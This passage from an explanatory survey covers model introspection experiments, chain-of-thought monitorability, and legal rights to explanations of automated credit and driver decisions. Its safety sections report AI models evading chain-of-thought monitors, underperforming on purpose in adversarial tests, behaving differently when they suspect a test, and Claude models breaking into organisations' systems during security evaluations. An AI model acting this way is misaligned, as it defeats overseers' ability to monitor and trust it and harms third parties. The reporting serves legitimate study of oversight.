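Claude's mistake about addition leaves open whether models can ever report on their own activations. To test whether they can, a researcher needs to know what is in the activations before asking the model. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, ensured this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding something to the activations himself.

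His method, concept injection, uses steering. He computed a direction for a concept, such as a word or a style of writing, by taking the difference between a model's activations with and without it. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. When he injected the direction for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting.

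With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs with no injection, it never reported one. Opus 4.1 reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it must have had a source of information other than its own output. In earlier demonstrations, such as the Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude, the model could have detected its obsession by reading what it had written.

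In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If he also injected the direction for bread into the activations before that reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Claude seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations, though the invented reasons show that a true report and a false one can easily appear together.

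Lindsey calls the ability unreliable, and later work supports him. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, and also got 20%. But performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the question slightly, for example by offering a choice of concepts. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. That suggests it could detect a disturbance in its activations without reliably identifying what it was.

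A concept injected by a researcher is also much simpler than a calculation, so noticing one injected concept in five doesn't show that a model can report how two paths combined to give 95. Researchers are still pursuing the idea of models that interpret themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of six directions for research on mechanisms and discusses how to validate what such models report.

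### Reasoning text in the newest models

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour or intentions from its chain of thought. OpenAI did so when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

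OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests where it was told to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In other evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the problem may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks.

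That argument depends on how much a model can calculate without writing out its steps. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

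The decline has since continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch some sabotage attempts.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting what models wrote in their chains of thought influence their training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good without changing what it does, and later models may inherit the habit. But Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models does not depend much on being able to monitor this reasoning.

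For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's main difficulty was that the model often voiced suspicion of being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it did so more than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's main worry about this assessment is that Anthropic argues from how each model differs from the last, and so may keep using an old argument after it has stopped being credible.

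A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. In its automated audits, Anthropic therefore had an investigator use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge score the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

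These scores could reveal something the model doesn't say, but only if the investigator and the judge read its internal states correctly. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits overstate its safety, and the 43% figure doesn't measure by how much.

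## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Researchers could look inside Claude to compare how it did arithmetic with how it said it did, but a customer who fails a company's credit check usually can't even rerun the check, so she depends on what the company tells her. European law gives her a right to an explanation, and a dispute over a cheap phone contract led the EU's highest court to define what that explanation must contain.

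### The dispute

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

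CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company challenged the order and lost in 2019, but Vienna's city council then rejected CK's request to enforce it. She took the council to the city's administrative court.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an article from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what that court thought CK should receive: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The court also wanted her to see other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She might have been able to use them to check that the company had described the rule it really used. But the scores were other people's data, and Dun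 & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the company had to explain, and whether trade secrets could limit the answer.

### The rights in the GDPR and the AI Act

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) sets out three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without considering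 it.

Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score and a phone operator refused the contract. Dun & Bradstreet might therefore have argued that it had decided nothing, and the operator could have said it didn't know how the score worked. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, had already closed most of this loophole. As Rijo explains, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

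The EU's AI Act adds a separate right in Article 86, which applies from 2 December 2027 to most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by a decision may ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is wider than Article 22 in that it also covers decisions a human makes based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CDBF expects that CK's case could help courts interpret Article 86.

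### What the court required

The CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on 27 February 2025. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied when it used her data to produce her credit profile. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The CJEU reasoned partly from the purpose of the right, which is to let people use their other rights under the GDPR, such as the right to contest a decision.

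The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain. The CJEU held that a company does not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail. The company also can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. Much of what the Vienna court had wanted to give CK would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. Miller similarly argued from psychology that most lay people can't turn a chain of causes into an explanation.

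The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the duty. If Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a clear and convincing explanation based on factors its system had ignored, it would not have explained the procedure it applied. However, a short explanation of a complicated model has to leave things out, which can make it less faithful, and the court gave no test for deciding which omissions are acceptable.

The ruling was more specific about trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. EU countries can't replace this case-by-case judgement with a general rule that trade secrets come first.

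*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls this a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. But the procedure shows the details to someone outside the company, who may be able to check the explanation against them. An Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025, and Rijo reports that it gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

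### What would have changed the decision

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court might find CK's credit score sufficiently explained if the company told her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

This is close to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for decisions under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what they would need to change to get a better result. They argued that companies could do much of this without revealing how their models work.

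To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y is the score she needs. The first term penalises altered data whose score differs from y. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to y, so the result should be a small change that still reverses the decision.

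Changes in income and in missed payments have different units, so the program needs a common scale. Wachter and her co-authors used

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies from person to person. A change therefore counts as large if few people differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to favour changing a few features over changing many slightly, which shortens the explanation.

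The applicant for the refused loan had an income of £20,000, 4 missed payments and a score of 20. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. She would reach 50 with 1 missed payment instead of 4, or with an income of £45,000 instead of £20,000. The bank can therefore choose between two counterfactuals that each change only one feature.

The formula picks the closer one, but the answer depends on whose data the bank uses to measure typical variation:

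| People used to measure variation | MAD of income | MAD of missed payments | Distance if income changes | Distance if missed payments change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £10,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Approved applicants | £10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

If the bank uses all its applicants, it will tell her that she would have got the loan with three fewer missed payments. If it uses only the approved ones, who seldom miss payments, it will tell her that she needed £25,000 more income. Both statements are true. The choice of which applicants to use is like the choice of baseline for Shapley values, and is just as hard for the applicant to see.

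With twenty features there may be hundreds of counterfactuals, many of which change several features at once. Wachter and her co-authors suggested giving people several different ones, but a long list would not be concise. The most useful counterfactual depends on what the applicant wants to do. She can't undo a missed payment, so a counterfactual about missed payments won't help her get the loan next week. But if the bank has recorded 4 missed payments and she has missed only 1, she can use that counterfactual to contest the decision.

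The judgment gives counterfactuals only limited support. The CJEU said only that a national court might find it sufficiently clear to tell customers how different data would have changed the result. It did not require companies to give such an explanation or say that one counterfactual would be enough. The customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how. She could not learn from "You would have passed with an income of £45,000" whether the company also considered her age or address. A table showing how the result changes with each kind of data would fit the court's wording better.

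Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can test them. CK has no such access, but a court-appointed expert could have it.

### SCHUFA and the need for a refusal

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted to know how the agency had calculated their scores. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with the data it held and a table of the scores it had passed to other companies over the previous year. According to Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), the table included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of a person's credit history, but did not show how these ratings combined into a score.

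The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the main factors. The Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside and sent the cases back. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Dresden court had not established that the scores had harmed anyone. To have a claim under this provision of the current law, a person must show that another company relied heavily on her score and made a decision that significantly affected her.

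But the court made that requirement much easier to meet. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company turned her down at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive, whereas six higher regional courts had demanded more proof.

SCHUFA welcomed the result, since it had won all four appeals. But the court's reasoning also helps consumers. According to Rijo, if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. The court also found that the 2023 letters would not have been sufficient.

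These cases concern an old scoring method. dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt zu Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that in March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that it says consumers can follow more easily, and that it plans to abolish the old one by the end of 2028. From 20 November 2026, a new German law will also require SCHUFA to explain its calculations clearly. According to Reuters, this duty will apply whether or not the consumer has lost a contract.

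### Drivers who didn't know that software had decided

A right to ask for an explanation is little use to someone who doesn't know that software made the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026, partly because it found that Uber had not properly told drivers that decisions to block their accounts were automated, in breach of Articles 13 and 14. It also found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had blocked accounts with no human involved, in breach of Article 22. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) traces the case to a complaint by 171 French drivers.

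Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber temporarily suspended drivers when its software inferred that they had taken detours to raise fares or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The regulator said that the software had also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings.

Uber denies ever automating permanent removals. It says the suspensions were usually brief and the fine is disproportionate, since it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It told Reuters it would appeal, and Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reported on 22 August that it had appealed. Such appeals often take years, and courts often reduce or cancel the fines.

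### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has for much longer required lenders to give reasons, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

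The American duty is less demanding in other ways. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against her. She may therefore learn which factors mattered but not how much any of them would have had to change for her to be approved.

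The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These two baselines can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal. The CJEU, by contrast, did not discuss whom a customer should be compared with.

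In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, stated in a circular on complex algorithms that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on whether a particular circular remains in force.

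### When the explainer is also the opponent

Companies often generate such reasons with feature attribution, and the German ruling may encourage this because it emphasizes how each type of data counts. Attribution works well if a score is a simple weighted sum. For more complicated models, it fits the CJEU's suggestion badly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common methods can't reliably show how such a model's output would change if a person's data changed.

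Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues make a broader objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposed interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan may want to avoid a lawsuit, while the applicant wants grounds for one. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the data for comparison. There is usually no single correct choice, so the bank can pick the explanation that suits it best without saying anything the applicant could prove false.

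Whoever controls the model can influence the explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc methods can't achieve the transparency that these laws aim for. They want lawmakers to specify what explanations are meant to achieve, because other measures may often achieve it better. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, for example, testing the model's decisions across many applicants may be more effective than giving each of them a list of reasons.

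This objection is weaker when the law demands a claim that a court can test, such as "If you had missed only one payment, you would have got the loan". The bank can still choose a true claim and leave out something embarrassing, such as that a different postcode would also have got her the loan. To find that out, the court would have to test changes the bank hadn't mentioned.

A lender could avoid much of the problem by using a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends, because the rules that produced the decision would also be an explanation the applicant could understand. But the lender would have to reveal at least part of its formula, and many lenders and credit agencies treat their formulas as trade secrets.

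## What regulators of AI can do with an explanation

Regulators can demand documents, question staff and compare thousands of decisions, while a customer the company has turned down sees only what it sends her. Regulators usually want to know about the whole system, such as whether it discriminates or is safe to sell. Governments often say that explanations will help. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. He studied five laws and policies, partly by interviewing people involved in them, to find out what officials wanted explanations for.

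### Five uses in law and policy

The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit is the most specific of the five. It is meant to help applicants improve their credit or correct errors, and to deter discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions. A short list of the main factors in a decision can serve both purposes. An officer at one lender has argued that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable disclosing publicly what their model relies on. Some analysts say the notices that give applicants these reasons have little practical value for consumers.

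Officials also have to apply this rule to technology that its drafters did not foresee, and their interpretation can change with the administration. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed the rule's flexibility under the first Trump administration, but under Biden it warned that reasons taken from an approximate copy of a model might not be accurate enough. That warning casts doubt on methods like LIME. O'Shaughnessy thinks such rules may lead lenders to prefer readable models for important decisions.

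Banks can also use explanations in their internal risk management. In 2011 American financial regulators asked banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who were independent of the developers, understood the model and had enough influence to get it changed. The guidance recommended using several statistical tests because one is rarely sufficient, and O'Shaughnessy thinks the same approach suits explanation methods. If LIME and SHAP give different explanations of a model, a risk team can investigate why, whereas a lender writing to an applicant has to choose between them. But the guidance wasn't binding, and O'Shaughnessy expects this approach to work best where companies and regulators both want to avoid bad models, and less well where their interests conflict.

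Insurance regulators have stronger powers, and in some American states they must approve an insurer's method of setting prices before it can sell policies. A Colorado law of 2021 targets insurers whose use of outside consumer data and predictive models results in unfair discrimination. Colorado's regulator said that outcomes must have "a rational explanation", but it has few staff to oversee hundreds of insurers. O'Shaughnessy doubts that the regulator could tell from a technical explanation whether a model discriminates. The regulator's early plans therefore focused on results, and insurers would estimate their customers' race from names and addresses and compare how the model treated each group. Explanations would mostly help insurers' own developers find which data caused a gap between groups. The public can't check this work, because the law keeps what insurers tell the regulator confidential.

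Explanations could also serve as evidence in court. Someone harmed by an AI system in the EU normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose documents and logs. In some cases, courts could also have presumed the causal link once the claimant had proved the fault and shown that the link was reasonably likely, unless the company disproved it. An expert witness might have used an explanation of the model to support such a claim, though explanations rarely prove that a model caused a particular harm. But AI developers have no agreed standards for using explanation methods, so a developer who had never used any could argue that they were too unreliable to be worth using. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the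 proposal.

Idaho took the broadest approach in 2019, with a law on the tools that help judges decide whether to hold accused people in jail until trial. It opens all the documents, data and records used to build such a tool to public inspection, and developers can't withhold them as trade secrets. The law gives defence lawyers and researchers the material to produce their own explanations, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a tool. The original bill would also have banned any tool that was not "free from bias", but a computer scientist told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict. The bill passed almost unanimously without the ban.

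Such a law depends on outsiders having the time and skill to use it. By 2023 a national organisation had cited it to obtain records, but the Idaho groups O'Shaughnessy consulted had no sustained project on these tools. The state's largest county was still using a simple questionnaire.

O'Shaughnessy concludes that technical explanations are often too complex for overworked regulators and too uncertain for pass-or-fail rules, and that they cover only a small part of a system. He finds broad disclosure much easier for legislators to impose. His five cases, four of them American, can't show how common these problems are, but they come from quite different kinds of law.

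### Writing a clearer rule

Vague rules may be part of the difficulty. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed official communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK since 2018. They found that policies often rested on "coarse notions" of explanation, possibly because officials saw explanations mainly as a way to manage risk and because nobody agreed on what a valid one was. For example, the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI barely mentioned explainability. The ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group were more careful, and distinguished explaining a system's decision from explaining its purpose and design. Nannini and colleagues worry that vague terms let companies decide what counts as an explanation, which makes it easy to claim ethical principles without acting on them.

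In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tried to write better explainability policies. They paired a sociology undergraduate with a computer science undergraduate for ten weeks, with academic advisers from both fields. In each of seven weeks, the sociology student drafted a policy and the computer science student tried to comply with it, using models that predicted outcomes such as heart disease or loan default. The computer science student also often looked for loopholes by designing an obviously bad model or explanation that still met the policy's wording.

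One early draft required developers to state the "confidence" of each output, but the engineering side asked whether this meant the model's own estimate, its accuracy or a score from the explanation tool. The policy student tried requiring "industry best practices" instead, then dropped the requirement because the industry had no agreed practices. He also tried limiting explanations to three lines of 12-point type. This prevented long-winded explanations but left too little room for useful ones and excluded pictures.

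By the seventh week, the draft stated its purpose and audiences. It required a plain-language guide, with one example of good use and one of misuse, and an explanation of how the tool had reached a particular decision. People affected by a decision also had to be told that an AI tool was involved, what personal data it used and how to report misuse. A week earlier, the team had realised that a SHAP plot does not show that a patient understands anything, and that developers would often have to test their explanations on people, but this draft did not require proof that the explanations worked. The team was also judging its own drafts, and the student looking for loopholes had much less at stake than a company facing a fine.

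### Giving the rule to developers

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment by an overlapping team, tested whether developers would write useful explanations if they had such a policy. The participants were 194 graduate students on a course about building machine-learning systems. Most students on the course had some data science experience from work, research or an internship. The participants spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary device that photographs a patient's eye and grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Each had to write a general guide to the device and an explanation of one diagnosis.

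In the first experiment, 124 participants received either a one-sentence policy or the same sentence followed by a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the purpose as helping people work with AI, some as preserving their dignity, and some gave none. Complying did not affect participants' grades. Neither the policy's length nor its stated purpose made much difference to what they wrote.

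In the second experiment, all 70 participants received the detailed policy, wrote for nurses and patients, and lost marks if they didn't comply. Compliance improved on most requirements, but only 20% of participants told patients what personal data the device had used, and 47% said how to report misuse or harm. The policy called for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Across both experiments, only four explanations of a diagnosis met that standard, and no participant met it in both documents.

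Enforcement had even less effect on the quality of the explanations. The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to someone without machine learning expertise. In almost half of the explanations of a diagnosis, participants highlighted parts of the eye without saying what the highlighting meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels. In a much better explanation, a participant told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and to see an eye specialist urgently. Enforcement did make participants more likely to describe how the device would fit into clinical work, especially in the guides for nurses.

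The researchers had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, but they made these judgements themselves and did not test the explanations on patients or nurses. The participants also lacked the medical experts and consultants that a manufacturer of such a device would have. The results may therefore have little bearing on heavily regulated companies. They are more worrying for the many ordinary products whose developers would have only a policy document to guide them. One participant complained that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of documentation.

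### A rule that nobody can satisfy

Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that some rules may be impossible for even a skilled and willing developer to follow, because they require explanations to be both simple and accurate.

Suppose a bank divides its applicants into eight income bands of equal size, from the lowest to the highest, and its model makes these decisions:

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
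|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | refuse | refuse | lend | refuse | lend | lend | refuse | lend |

The simplest explanation has one cut-off, such as "the bank lends from band 3 upwards". This is wrong about bands 4 and 7, a quarter of the applicants, and no other single cut-off does better. Three cut-offs can reduce the error to one band in eight, or 12.5%, and eliminating the error takes five. If a regulator allowed at most three cut-offs and 10% error, no explanation could satisfy both limits.

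Rao measures the complexity of an explanation in bits instead of cut-offs. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs as the explanation. For a model f, let κ(δ) be the lowest complexity of any explanation whose error is at most δ. A rule that limits complexity to k and error to δ is impossible to satisfy if

k < κ(δ).

In the example, counting cut-offs, κ(10%) is 5 and k is 3.

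This follows directly from the definitions, but Rao goes further and concludes from the same framework that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. A government would have to limit how complex models may be, accept a stated amount of error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The argument is weakest where it moves from some error to an error large enough to matter. A very complex model might follow one simple cut-off except in a few odd cases, and a simple explanation of it would then rarely be wrong. A regulator also can't calculate κ for a real model, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. And the conflict largely disappears when the law requires an explanation of only a single decision. The bank can accurately tell an applicant in band 4 that it would have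 lent to her in band 3 or band 5, which is short enough for anyone to understand. This fits another of Rao's results, that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. The argument does give legislators a good reason to say how much error they will accept, since "full explainability" would allow none.

### Showing that a danger is absent

Rare errors matter much more when a government decides whether a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is safe. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work on one prompt in a million. An explanation that left out only the sabotage would still match the model's behaviour on 99.9999% of prompts.

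The government wants to know whether a model contains any dangerous mechanism, and accurate explanations of its harmless answers can't settle that. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows how Claude reached 95, but not what Claude would do if someone gave it control of a company's servers. To rule out a dangerous mechanism, researchers would need an explanation of the whole network, including its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Anthropic's graphs usually failed to explain the model's response to even a single prompt.

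Testing also leaves gaps, because nobody can test every prompt and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that such behaviour was becoming more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. These gaps are a good reason to examine a model's activations as well as its behaviour.

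Anthropic has begun to include such evidence in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations that seemed to represent being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, and that Anthropic described its interpretability tools as a complement to its testing. The later audits of Mythos 5.2 also used such tools to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In these cases, interpretability mainly helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its other tests.

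### Explaining what went wrong

A regulator may also need an explanation after an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

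Even this review missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found it in August, in another batch of transcripts it came across while collecting material for the testing organisation METR. Anthropic said that further analysis found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, in the same period, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

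Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the incidents it investigated. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An evaluator could use these explanations to design further tests, such as giving a model increasingly obvious signs that a system is real and seeing when the model stops. But the explanations describe patterns in Claude's behavior, which many different mechanisms could produce. If Anthropic trained the model until the patterns disappeared from its tests, a regulator would still not know whether the cause was gone.

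### Checking a claim without the weights

Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the incidents independently. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

How much an outsider can check depends on this kind of access:

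| What the outsider has | What she can check |
|---|---|
| The published report and ordinary use of the model | Whether the model behaves as described on prompts she chooses |
| Transcripts and interviews with staff | Whether the developer's account fits the records, and whether it left out any incidents in them |
| Weights and activations | Whether a claimed mechanism exists, and what happens when she changes it |

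Transcripts are enough to check whether Claude ignored signs that it was on the real internet, but not to check a claim that a certain feature represents suspicion of being tested. An outsider without the model's weights could design an experiment for that, choose the prompts and ask the developer to run it. This would be better than accepting the developer's own examples, but the developer would still control the model and the tools, and would have an interest in the result. Bordt and colleagues saw the same difficulty in a bank's explanation of a refused loan.

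### Whether the law should require interpretability

So far, the United States has treated interpretability mainly as research to fund. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, and that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions. One of these is a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA. The plan's reasoning is that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The EU has more binding rules. Its AI Act, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, requires documentation for general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose systemic risks.

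Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the law should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought the field was too young for governments to demand particular methods. Anthropic has invested heavily in this research and would find such a rule easier to follow than most of its competitors would. Still, disclosure would let outsiders see what a developer had and had not looked for.

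Others would rather rely on testing, audits and documentation. O'Shaughnessy's reasons are practical, since a regulator with few experts can more easily check whether a company has kept records or whether its model treats groups differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a more technical reason. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) argues that current approaches to interpretability are unlikely to give high confidence that an advanced model is safe, and that developers should use them as one layer of defence among several. He and Amodei could both support a duty to disclose. They differ more over how reliable the methods are likely to become, and so over whether a government could ever require a clean result before a model is released.

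O'Shaughnessy suggests that technical standards could eventually help by giving regulators a few sets of explanation requirements to choose from, depending on the audience and purpose. For frontier models, such a standard would have to treat positive and negative findings differently. If researchers find signs of a dangerous mechanism and the danger disappears when they switch it off, a regulator has a strong reason to delay the release. If they find nothing, the regulator first needs to know how often the same tools find dangerous mechanisms deliberately planted in a model.

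## What the older and the mechanistic methods share

Feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability use many of the same calculations, and their methods go wrong in many of the same ways. Researchers often present them as separate technologies, and a regulator choosing among tools for explaining AI might think of them that way too.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of articles beginning with *Zoom In*. At the time, most machine-learning research concerned images, and interpretability mostly meant heatmaps. Olah has said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which researchers were starting to distrust. In 2021, he and others at Anthropic compared the new work to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the compiled version that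 a computer runs.

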